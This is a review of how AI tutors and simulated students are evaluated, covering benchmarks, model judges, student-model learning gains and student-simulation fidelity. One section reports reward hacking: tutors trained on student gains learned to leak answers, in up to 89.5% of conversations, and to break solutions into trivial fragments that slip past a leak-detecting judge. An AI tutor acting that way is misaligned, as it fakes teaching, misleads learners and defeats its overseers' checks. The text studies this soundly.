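Benchmarks like these measure how well a model detects the errors they contain. They can rule out unsuitable models, since one that misses a wrong multiplication in a two-step solution is not ready to mark homework. But a model's detection rate may not carry over to other errors. The model whose score fell from 78.3 to 37.3 faced both harder problems and answers from stronger models, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

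All the flawed solutions so far come from language models, so the scores don't show whether a marker would diagnose a pupil's mistake, such as reading "11/8 of the price" as "$11 off for every $8". Zeng and colleagues similarly note that their own data reflect the habits of one small model, and they recommend adding solutions from other models and from people.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a classroom. It takes its flawed solutions from MathDial, a set of conversations in which human teachers tutored simulated students, so real students did not make the mistakes.

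Their results show that two of the four tasks are easy to confuse. A model listed as GPT-4o (GPT-4o mini in the description of the set-up) scored 0.84 on "mistake correction" but only 0.37 on locating the mistake. In this benchmark, correction means reaching the right final answer after reading a conversation that contains a wrong one. A model can do that by ignoring the student's work and solving the problem from scratch, so the 0.84 is not evidence that it can write a useful correction. The best score for location was 0.57, from LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model specialised for tutoring.

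### Using a model to judge the feedback

Scoring a written correction is harder because many different replies could be good. Macina and colleagues trained a small model to rank teachers' replies, with guiding questions ranked higher and replies that give away part of the solution ranked lower. On 482 test cases, it ranked an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges did so less than 70% of the time.

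By this measure, a model could solve problems well and still teach poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the problems, but the judge preferred its replies to the human teachers' only 6% of the time. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, report a similar gap in leading models, which did well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles. However, the judge rewards a particular style of teaching, so it might give a high score to a well-phrased question about the wrong step.

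*AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human labels on whether a reply identifies the mistake, locates it, offers guidance and makes the next step clear. Each was labelled yes, no or "to some extent". GPT-5 matched the human label 66% of the time on average, and Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, 47%. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on human labels reached 72%, though it tended to answer yes slightly too often. An error rate of about a third is a serious problem for any study that relies on a model for the final judgment of feedback quality.

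### SEFL: training on invented mistakes

Zhang, Dilling and colleagues (2025), in *SEFL*, used a student-teacher pipeline to produce training data for small feedback models. It has six stages:

1. The teacher model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes an assignment based on a passage of educational web text.
2. The student model, another copy of Llama 3.1 70B, writes an answer with deliberate errors.
3. The teacher model comments on each error.
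4. An automatic filter removes badly formatted examples and those in which a comment doesn't refer to an error.
5. The researchers train five smaller models on the resulting 19,841 examples.
6. Three people and four model judges compare each trained model's feedback with that of its untrained version, using 150 samples.

Five of the six stages have no human check. In the sixth, the raters also judged whether the assignment, answer and feedback belonged together, and found that they did in over 75% of cases. This measures relevance but doesn't establish whether each planted error was really an error. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 plant errors similarly and found the results over 90% accurate, but one of its "errors" replaced 8/3 with the equivalent 2 and 2/3.

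The human raters mostly preferred the trained models. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the three raters chose the trained version 94%, 77% and 81% of the time. Of the four model judges, two chose it 55% and 65% of the time, while Command R+ chose it 10% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 19%. Researchers who relied on either Command R+ or DeepSeek-V3 would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

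Zhang and colleagues report moderate to substantial agreement between raters and judges, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.63. Those values can't hold for every rater-judge pair on this model, because a rater who picks one version 94% of the time and a judge that picks it 10% of the time can agree on at most 16% of the comparisons.

A preference for the trained version also doesn't mean that its feedback is good. The raters noticed that neither version pointed out when an answer was too short or incomplete. The physics graders had the same trouble pointing out a missing field component. Training on planted errors may do little to fix this, since a planted error is usually something written in the answer rather than something left out.

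### Dean of LLM Tutors: imitating real coursework

For *DeanLLM*, first called Dean of LLM Tutors, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) started from real computer-science coursework that they could not publish. They had o3-pro imitate each assignment description and o4-mini imitate each student's submission, matching its level of detail, correctness, style and approximate length. An automatic check rejected imitations that preserved names or student numbers. This produced 1,000 synthetic submissions from 155 assignments in 59 courses. Unlike SEFL, this method bases each synthetic submission on a real one, though its mistakes may still differ from those in the original.

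Eight teacher models wrote feedback on 200 of the synthetic submissions. Three researchers then labelled the feedback on 16 dimensions. Six covered content, such as clarity and specificity, and seven covered educational effectiveness, such as advice on next steps. The other three covered hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the submission, the feedback itself or known facts. The labels were the standard for testing how well models review feedback. The table gives Cohen's kappa for two of these models and for the human coders.

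| Reviewer | Content | Effectiveness | Hallucinations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, with examples in the prompt | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 100 labelled cases | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Human coders, average | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The trained GPT-4.1 appears to match the human coders overall, but it is much worse than they are at detecting hallucinations, arguably the most important job for a reviewer that screens feedback before students see it. The overall kappa overstates the model's ability because it pools all 16 dimensions. Few comments contain a hallucination and most are clear, so a reviewer can get much of its kappa by giving each dimension its usual score. Another version of GPT-4.1, trained on 45 cases with written explanations, reached 0.57 overall despite a kappa of zero for content.

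The human labels for hallucinations are not fully independent either, because the coders could consult verdicts from o3 and o3-pro while they worked. The verdicts from these two models then matched the coders' labels more closely than those from the other prompted reviewers did. The human figures also come from a separate calibration set of only 16 feedback texts.

Qian and colleagues then used the trained GPT-4.1 to score 2,000 pieces of feedback from ten teacher models, half on real submissions and half on synthetic ones. It marked 99.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's feedback as free of hallucinations, compared with 80.5% of GPT-4.1 nano's. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but a reviewer with a kappa of 0.36 is too unreliable to establish that only 0.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's feedback contains hallucinations. For educational effectiveness, o3 scored highest with 83 out of 100, and the Gemini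 Flash models scored about 73. Feedback earns points on this measure for including comments on the task, the student's working process, self-monitoring and next steps. No student received any of the feedback, so it is unknown whether students would have learned more from o3's comments than from Gemini Flash's.

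## Judging a teacher model by how much the student model improves

Researchers can test a teacher model's feedback by giving it to a student model and checking whether the student model's answers improve. This is more direct than judging how the feedback reads, because feedback can read well without helping. The student model takes a pre-test, the teacher model tutors it, and the student model takes a post-test. Researchers attribute the difference between the two scores to the teacher model.

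### The gain, and how copying can produce it

For N questions, the gain is

G = (number correct on the post-test − number correct on the pre-test) / N.

If the post-test repeats the same questions, G also equals the number of answers that changed from wrong to right after tutoring minus the number that changed from right to wrong, all divided by N.

Suppose a student model gets 40 of 100 questions right. Teacher A then gives it the answers to 20 of the questions it missed, without explaining them. The student model copies these answers and scores 60 when it retakes the test, so Teacher A's gain is 20 percentage points. On 100 new questions about the same material, the student model still scores 40. The whole gain came from answer leakage, in which a student model copies solutions that the teacher model gave away.

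Teacher B explains the method without giving answers. After its lesson, the student model scores 50 on the original questions and 48 on new ones. Teacher A ranks first if the post-test repeats the original questions, while Teacher B ranks first if the post-test uses new ones.

### Whether better solvers make better teachers

*EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) compared 14 teacher models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions, from undergraduate to doctoral level. The student model, Llama 3.1 70B, got 47.7% right on the pre-test. The teacher model was shown each question, the student model's reasoning and whether its answer was right, but not the answer options. After five exchanges, the student model answered the same question again with the conversation still in its prompt. A third model, GPT-4o, compared a sample of the dialogues, but its evaluations did not affect the measured gains in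 the student model's score.

*Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 teacher models on questions from 60 datasets. It averaged the gains of four much weaker student models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, MiniCPM 2B and InternLM2.5 1.8B. Each teacher had three turns per question and had to judge for itself whether the latest answer was right. Zhou and colleagues write that the teachers never saw the answer options, but the sample teacher prompt in their appendix includes them.

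The table shows the gains in percentage points for some of the teachers, with each one's rank in brackets.

| Teacher model | EducationQ (of 14) | Teach2Eval (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 (1st) | 7.1 (10th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 (2nd) | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 (3rd) | not tested |
| o1-mini | 5.8 (4th) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.4 (5th) | 10.1 (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 (6th) | 1.8 (22nd) |
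| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 (9th) | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 9.8 (2nd) |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 8.6 (5th) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | not tested | 6.9 (11th) |

In EducationQ, Shi and colleagues concluded that teaching ability does not rise steadily with size or general reasoning skill. Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 405B, and the 8B model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Teach2Eval, gains mostly rose with size within a family. For Qwen2.5, they were 3.9 points at 7B, 5.5 at 14B, 6.9 at 32B and 10.1 at 72B. The two studies' results also differ for individual models. Llama 3.1 70B produced twice the gain of Qwen2.5 72B in EducationQ, but Qwen was well ahead in Teach2Eval.

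The studies differ in too many ways to settle the cause, but the information the teachers received probably matters. In EducationQ, even a weak teacher model is told when the student model is wrong, whereas in Teach2Eval the teacher has to judge this itself. Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged only 54% of the first answers in Teach2Eval, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5 72B.

Strong solvers may have a second advantage in Teach2Eval, because its prompt lets the teacher model guide the student model "in any way you want". A teacher model can solve the problem and state the answer, so that the student model only has to match it to an option. One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The question asks how many cookies four characters have in total. The student model leaves out one character, and the teacher model gives a useful hint by pointing this out. The student model then correctly calculates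 298 but selects the option for 318. It changes its choice after the teacher model confirms that 298 is the correct total, but this second correction only fixes a mismatched option and teaches no arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues designed Teach2Eval as a test of general ability, and it works well for that purpose. Its rankings correlated at 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.92 with LiveBench, two public leaderboards, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 for the models' accuracy when they answered directly. Such close agreement with general leaderboards is a reason for caution when using it to measure teaching. Still, the gains reflect more than the ability to solve the questions, since Qwen2.5 32B had the highest direct accuracy but ranked 11th as a teacher.

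EducationQ has better protection against leakage. Its prompt tells the teacher not to reveal answers, and the eight people who reviewed 50 pairs of dialogues found no case where a teacher did. Their majority preference also matched the evaluator model's in 39 of the 50 pairs. But a teacher can still raise the score without teaching much, by letting the student model know that its first answer was wrong.

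On the 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the student model got 105 wrong on the pre-test. If it ruled out each wrong choice and guessed among the other three options, it would fix about 35 of them, a gain of 17.7 points. The best teacher's gain on these questions was 12.6 points. The other 1,300 questions have ten options, and the same guessing would gain about 5.8 points on them, more than 11 of the 14 teachers achieved. The experiment should therefore have included a control teacher that says only "right" or "wrong". These figures don't show that the teachers were useless, because a real student model may stick to its first answer instead of guessing.

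The gain also doesn't show how often tutoring does harm. Llama 3.1 70B fixed 200 wrong answers, only slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 188. But Gemini turned 75 right answers into wrong ones, compared with 36 for Llama, and this difference accounts for most of Llama's lead.

### Testing hints and worksheets before students use them

A student model's improvement can also be used to check a single piece of feedback. In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) used it to decide whether a hint was good enough to show to a person. GPT-4 wrote the hints, and the weaker GPT-3.5 was the student model.

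In one example, a student's program should detect palindromes, but it reverses a list in place and then compares the list with itself, so it accepts every string. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence hint for the student and a longer explanation of the bug. GPT-3.5 then repaired the program in two of ten attempts without the explanation and six of ten with it, so the system accepted the hint.

The system accepts an explanation only if it does not reduce the number of successful repairs and either leads to at least five successes in ten or adds at least three successes. If the hint fails, GPT-4 tries again, up to three times in all, and after that the system shows nothing.

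Phung and colleagues tested the system on 79 real buggy programs in three sets. Human experts rated 95% to 98% of the accepted hints as good, compared with 82% to 93% when the system showed every hint. However, between 12% and 27% of the programs got no hint. Most of the improvement came from the set on basic algorithms, where the share of good hints rose from 82% to 95%. That set has only 25 programs, and in the other two the difference is one or two hints.

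With GPT-4 as the student model, the share of good hints in the basic set fell to 85%, because GPT-4 tended to repair the program even when the explanation was wrong. This is an argument for weak student models in general, since success by a model that doesn't need help isn't evidence that the help was good. However, a very weak model might fail to use good advice.

GPT-3.5, the student model, received the explanation, which describes the fix, while the real student would see only the hint. Revealing the fix to GPT-3.5 does no harm here, because the aim is to check whether GPT-4 diagnosed the bug correctly. However, the prompt also told GPT-3.5 to stop if it judged the explanation to be wrong. A rejection may therefore mean that GPT-3.5 classified the explanation as wrong, rather than that it tried to use the explanation and failed.

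He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, decided against simulating the student. They had first told GPT-4 to act as a complete novice watching an algebra video, and after six sentences of the transcript it could solve about 40% of the quiz. Comparing pre-test and post-test scores would have made the teaching look very effective, but the model was only using algebra it already knew.

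GPT-3.5 was given a description of a student and a worksheet, and estimated the probability that the student would solve each test problem after doing the worksheet. The average of these probabilities was the worksheet's predicted score. GPT-4 read the earlier worksheets with their scores and wrote new ones intended to score higher. The first worksheet had a predicted score of 20 out of 100, and a later one reached 87.

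Fifty-six people with teaching experience then compared ten of the worksheets in pairs. Their preferences correlated with the predicted scores at 0.66. With only ten worksheets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91, so the true agreement could be anywhere from negligible to excellent. The participants often saw no difference between worksheets with predicted scores of 60 to 90, so much of the later improvement may exist only in GPT-3.5's predictions.

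GPT-3.5 predicted that a beginner would do very well, scoring 87, after practising on a worksheet of three faulty problems, which is a good reason to doubt its predictions. The first problem asks how many giraffes and zebras are in a zoo, and the answer is 6.75 zebras. The other two, about theatre seats and flowers, don't have whole-number answers either.

### When the gain becomes a training reward

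Leakage gets worse when researchers train a teacher model to maximise the gain, because stating the answer is the easiest way to do it. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured this directly. They trained Qwen2.5 7B as a tutor through simulated conversations with Llama 3.1 8B about mathematics problems. After each conversation, the student model attempted the same problem several times. The reward was

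r = s − λ(1 − p),

where s is the share of those attempts that were correct and λ is the size of a penalty. The value of p is 1 if every verdict from a judge model accepted the tutoring, and 0 if any verdict rejected it for leaking the answer or being unhelpful.

Suppose a tutor that states the answer gets s = 1, and a tutor that gives only hints gets s = 0.4. After the leak penalty, the first earns 1 − λ and the second still earns 0.4. Leaking therefore earns more unless λ is at least 0.6, and the penalty applies only if the judge detects the leak.

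The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family to detect leaks.

| Tutor | Gain (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

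Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. A penalty of λ = 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered the gain by only about five points. The trade-off is not smooth, since the tutor with λ = 1.25 had a higher gain and less leakage than the one with λ = 1.0. This suggests that chance in training also affects the results and that small differences between settings don't mean much.

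The last row is the most encouraging. The judge found leaked solutions in 5.4% of conversations, so these leaks could add at most 5.4 points, even if each one turned a certain failure into a certain success. At least 15.8 of the 21.2 points must therefore come from conversations in which the judge found no leak. But a judge can miss partial leaks. Tutors with low penalties sometimes broke a solution into fragments as trivial as "2+3=?", which leave the student model almost nothing to work out.

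When the reward left out the student model's success and depended only on the judges' approval, the trained tutor leaked in just 3.4% of conversations, but the student model gained 7.6 points, less than it did with the tutor before training. Training for the judges' approval evidently did not make the tutor better at helping this student model solve problems.

All this training used one student model, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge. A tutor might learn phrases that work only on Llama 3.1 8B, and Adak and colleagues warn that tutors can learn such shortcuts from any single simulator. They also warn of circularity between the simulator and the judge, in which a tutor is rewarded for whatever the two models happen to favour.

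Researchers have tried to make the reward harder to exploit by changing the student. *Sherpa* (2026) trains teachers on the improvement of a weaker student model and varies the student's learning preferences so that no single teaching style always works. It avoids training the student model to imitate errors, because that can damage the model's ability to benefit from guidance. Yang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and use a simulator trained on real learners' records, arguing that a reward from a prompted model is only as good as the model's ability to stay in role. It is not yet known which approach produces better tutors for people.

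### Whether the ranking survives a change of student model

If the gain measures teaching ability, a teacher that does well with one student model should also do well with others. Shi and colleagues checked this for three of their 14 teachers on the GPQA Diamond questions. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Student model | Taught by Llama 3.1 70B | Taught by Qwen2.5 72B | Taught by Mistral Nemo |
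|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The teachers rank in the same order in every row, although the gains shrink considerably. In the main ranking, the winning teacher, Llama, taught a copy of itself, which could have given it an advantage. But Llama led Qwen by nine questions when the student model was Llama, eight when it was Qwen and nine when it was Mistral Nemo. If teaching a copy of itself had helped Llama much, its lead should have been largest with the Llama student.

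But these three teachers were far apart to begin with. In the full ranking, the models in seventh to tenth place are within half a point of one another, or about seven questions out of 1,498. Changing the student model cut some of the gains above by half, so it could easily change the order of these four models.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of student by leaving out one of their four student models at a time. The correlation with Chatbot Arena stayed between 0.907 and 0.911. This suggests that the average doesn't depend heavily on any one student, but a large change was unlikely because three of the four students remained each time. All four are also small models of similar ability. Comparing separate teacher rankings for each student model would have been a stronger test.

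In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor with a simulator that tracks which pieces of knowledge the student has mastered. Under three different simulators, the tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points above the model it started from, so the improvement isn't limited to one simulated student. These scores are a judge's ratings of the conversations, though, not gains on a test. In the main comparison, the ratings rose most for avoiding leaks and for encouraging students to reflect on their thinking, both of which the training rewarded directly. The accuracy rating rose by only 2.9 points.

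*Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) varied the student's engagement and kept the same five tutors. The tutors' overall order was the same in conversations of 10 and 20 turns, and the student's state changed the scores by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching judges mattered more. The correlation between the two judges was 0.80 for rankings and 0.48 for scores, and they disagreed mostly about the tutors in the middle of the ranking.

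Large differences between teachers seem to persist when the student model changes, in the few cases researchers have tried. There is no comparable evidence for small differences. Testing those would require ranking a large group of teachers separately under several unrelated student models, which none of these studies does.

### What a student model keeps from a lesson

Researchers can reset the student model between lessons, so every teacher gets exactly the same student, which no classroom trial can offer. The results are also repeatable. When Shi and colleagues ran three teachers twice on 448 questions, no student gain changed by more than 0.22 points between the two runs.

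The student model is very unlike a person. Tutoring doesn't change its parameters, so the improvement lasts only as long as the conversation stays in its prompt. The post-test therefore resembles an open-book exam in which the student can consult a full transcript of the lesson. Delaying the post-test would add no information, because the model's performance depends on whether the transcript is in its prompt, not on how much time has passed.

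EducationQ, Teach2Eval and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues all retested their student models on the original questions. New questions would at least show whether a student model can apply an explanation to a different problem. Evidence about people is also scarce, since only one of the 88 tutoring studies in Adak and colleagues' survey measured transfer or delayed retention.

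## Whether model answers resemble those of real students

The gains in these tutoring studies belong to student models. Whether students would gain as well depends on fidelity, meaning how closely a simulated student's answers and reactions match those of real students. Fidelity involves four separate comparisons:

- Share correct: the simulator gets as many questions right as students do.
- Difficulty: the questions it gets wrong most often are the ones students find hard.
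- Mistakes: its wrong answers are the ones students give.
- Reaction to teaching: after an explanation, its answers change the way students' answers do.

A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose 100 pupils and 100 simulated pupils work out 1/2 + 1/4.

| Answer | How a pupil might reach it | Real pupils | Simulated pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Correct method | 60 | 60 |
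| 2/6 | Adding the tops and the bottoms | 30 | 5 |
| 1/8 | Multiplying | 5 | 30 |
| 1/4 | Subtracting | 5 | 5 |

The simulator predicts the share of correct answers perfectly, but 30 of the real pupils add the denominators and only five of the simulated ones do. If a teacher model is very good at explaining why adding the denominators doesn't work, a test with this simulator will hardly show it.

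### Average scores on a national test

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) compared 11 models with American students on 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test for grades 4, 8 and 12. About half the questions cover mathematics and the rest cover reading.

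To place the models among the students, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts people's ability and questions' difficulty on a single scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that someone of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Srivatsa and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty as b = ln[(1 − p)/p], where p is the share of students who got it right. A question that 75% of students get right has a difficulty of −1.1. The average student has an ability of zero by convention, and so has a 75% chance of getting that question right, while a student with an ability of 1 has an 89% chance.

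The researchers then found the ability that best explained each model's right and wrong answers. They converted it to a percentile by assuming that students' abilities follow a bell curve, which puts an ability of 0 at the 50th percentile and an ability of 1 at the 84th.

The table gives some of these percentiles, first with a plain prompt and then with a prompt to answer as an average student in that grade. A model that imitated the average student perfectly would score at the 50th percentile.

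| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Reading, grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 99.3 → 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 98.2 → 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 99.7 → 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 94.3 → 67.9 |

The role prompt barely affected o3-mini, but it moved Qwen2.5-7B from far above the average student to far below. Qwen's reading percentile of 5.2 is close to the 4.1 expected from random guessing. Across all 11 models, the average distance from the 50th percentile was 25 to 42 points with the plain prompt and 15 to 31 points with the role prompt, depending on subject and grade.

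Mistral-7B came closest to the average student, staying within 20 points in every subject and grade with the role prompt. In mathematics it was already near the average without the prompt, so the match probably reflects its limited ability more than skill at imitation. Two models tuned for teaching were no better at imitating students than general models.

Scoring at the 50th percentile would show only that a language model answers about the same share of questions correctly as an average student. The Rasch model gives the same ability estimate to everyone with the same number of correct answers on a test, whichever questions they got right. A language model that failed the easy questions and solved the hard ones could therefore still be rated as an average student.

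### Which questions are hard

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, studied question difficulty directly, using 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the same national test. They had each of ten open models simulate a class of up to 300 students. A full class had 75 students at the test's "below basic" level, 105 at "basic", 75 at "proficient" and 45 at "advanced", and each prompt drew on the official description of the student's level. For every question, they compared the share of simulated students who answered correctly with the share of real students nationally who did.

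The table gives the correlations, along with the share of the questions each model solves when it isn't playing a student.

| Simulator | Solves on its own | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average of three Gemma models | – | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

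The last row has the best results, but the researchers seem to have picked those three models because they did well on these same questions, so the figures probably overstate slightly how well the models do.

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are weaker at mathematics often make better simulated students. Gemma 2 9B fits that pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B does not. It solves about as many questions as Gemma 3 27B (81% versus 83%), yet Gemma 3 27B had correlations above 0.70 in every grade. A model's family seems to matter at least as much as its mathematical ability.

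Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. With Gemma 2 9B, a class of 50 students with varied first names did at least as well in every grade as a class of 300 without names. Giving all 50 students the same name brought little benefit on average, and the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the name. The researchers don't know why names help, and they warn that the model may be acting out stereotypes. A simpler possibility is that varied names vary the prompt, and averaging over varied prompts removes noise. Random student numbers also helped, though less, which fits this explanation.

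A correlation ignores a constant error, so these figures don't show whether simulated students answer correctly as often as real students. They also don't show whether both groups make the same mistakes, which Acquaye and colleagues checked separately. The most popular wrong option among simulated students was also the most popular among real students for 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model.

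They describe this as modestly above chance, taking chance to be 25% for a question with four options. But only three of those options are wrong, so a wrong option picked at random would match a third of the time. The worst simulators were therefore at about chance on four-option questions. The method ranks questions fairly well but gives very little idea of which mistake a student will make.

### Why another study found that models misjudge difficulty

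Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, reached a much more negative conclusion about difficulty. They tested 21 models on about 4,200 questions from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Each model saw a question with its correct answer and rated how hard it was. The rank correlation between these ratings and the difficulty for real test-takers averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

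The results of the two studies agree when models rate questions instead of answering them in a role. When Acquaye and colleagues asked models directly what percentage of students would answer correctly, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14.

Li and colleagues also had the 21 models answer the questions as if they were a class of students, and estimated each question's difficulty from which models failed it. This worked no better than the average model's ratings, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.39, mainly because the models made too few mistakes, as in the physics studies. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70% were solved by at least nine in ten models.

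Prompting a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by only about a percentage point or less. GPT-5, for example, went from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics. In the simulated classrooms, by contrast, students at higher levels did score higher. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, to see how the models understood the idea, while Acquaye and colleagues supplied official descriptions. Also, the best classroom simulators were mid-sized Gemma models, which are more likely than GPT-5 to answer incorrectly. Nobody has run both methods with the same models on the same questions, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

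Another result hints that averaging accounts for much of the improvement. When Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over four prompts (no role, and a weak, average or strong student), the mean correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this rise to averaging out noise, not to successful role-play.

The results from Srivatsa and colleagues don't contradict those of the classroom study, which also used the national test, because a model can score far from the student average and still tend to miss the questions that students find hard.

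### Bugs written by GPT-4 and by programming students

Programming is a good subject for comparing mistakes because researchers have counted students' errors on a very large scale. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 to put bugs into five correct Java programs. It compared these bugs with those in an earlier study, which counted 18 kinds of mistake in 37 million attempts by students to compile Java code.

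When GPT-4 was given no information about students, 68.8% of its output contained bugs outside the 18 kinds. This figure overstates the difference from students, because many of these bugs were logic errors in programs that still compile, a type of error the earlier study did not report. For instance, 18.4% were loops that start or stop one step off, a mistake beginners often make. Other bugs were stranger, such as an "if" statement with nothing in the brackets, and it is hard to see what a student would have meant by that.

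When the prompt listed the 18 kinds with their frequencies among students, the share of GPT-4's output outside the list fell to 9.6%. MacNeil and colleagues report that the resulting distribution did not differ significantly from the students', but the test value they give is what a comparison of three broad groups (syntax, type and other errors) would produce. The individual mistakes match less well. Mismatched parentheses made up 33.1% of the students' mistakes and 17.6% of GPT-4's output, while stray semicolons after "if", "for" or "while" made up 2.1% and 8.0%.

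A second experiment gave a clearer result because it used a narrower set of problems. The comparison data came from 900 students who wrote loops over an array (a numbered list of values). The table shows each mistake's share as a percentage.

| Mistake | Students | GPT-4, given the list | GPT-4, given the list and frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.6 | 21 | 30 |
| Skips the first value | 20.9 | 21 | 21 |
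| Skips the last value | 7.5 | 21 | 19 |
| Reads before the start | 6.9 | 20 | 21 |

When GPT-4 was given only the list of four mistakes, it used them almost equally often. When it was also told how often students made each one, the share of its answers with the students' most common mistake rose from 21% to 30%, still less than half the share among real students. One likely reason is that each request asked for five examples, and a set of five that includes all four mistakes can't come close to the students' proportions.

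This is easy to fix when researchers have measured how common each mistake is. MacNeil and colleagues point out that an ordinary program could draw the mistakes at random in the right proportions and leave only the writing to the model. But the proportions differ between courses and tasks, so this method can't predict which mistakes students will make on a new exercise.

### What a pupil writes next

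*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated students' replies to a tutor with real pupils' replies, using 1,911 online conversations from Eedi, a learning platform. In each conversation, a human tutor helped a middle-school pupil with a multiple-choice mathematics question. The simulator received the conversation up to one of the tutor's messages and wrote the pupil's next message. The researchers trained some simulators on 1,147 of the conversations and tested every simulator on 382 others.

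The researchers used seven measures. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 with a plain role prompt, GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the pupil behaved in the conversation, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model they fine-tuned on the pupils' messages. Higher scores are better on every measure, and the last four run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, with summary | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned |
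|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message (such as an answer or a question) | 50.0% | 51.0% | 66.5% |
| Right when the pupil was right, wrong when the pupil was wrong | 59.3% | 67.6% | 55.6% |
| Same error, when the pupil was wrong | 2.2% | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Same change in the pupil's estimated knowledge | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Similar wording | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
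| Fit with the tutor's real next message | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Another model estimates the pupil's knowledge by predicting from the conversation whether the pupil will answer the tutor's next question correctly. The measure compares how much the real and simulated messages change that prediction.

GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt beats the fine-tuned model on only one measure, matching whether the pupil's answer was right or wrong, because both it and the pupils mostly answered correctly. This also helps explain why it reproduces so few errors, since a correct answer counts as a miss when the pupil was wrong, just as a different mistake would. Some other forms of prompting did slightly better than 2.2%, at around 3%. GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before answering and had a description of the measures in its prompt, did worse, at 0.9%.

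This matters for the tutoring results because Scarlatos and colleagues took the plain prompt, with minimal changes, from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who used a prompted student model to train their tutor.

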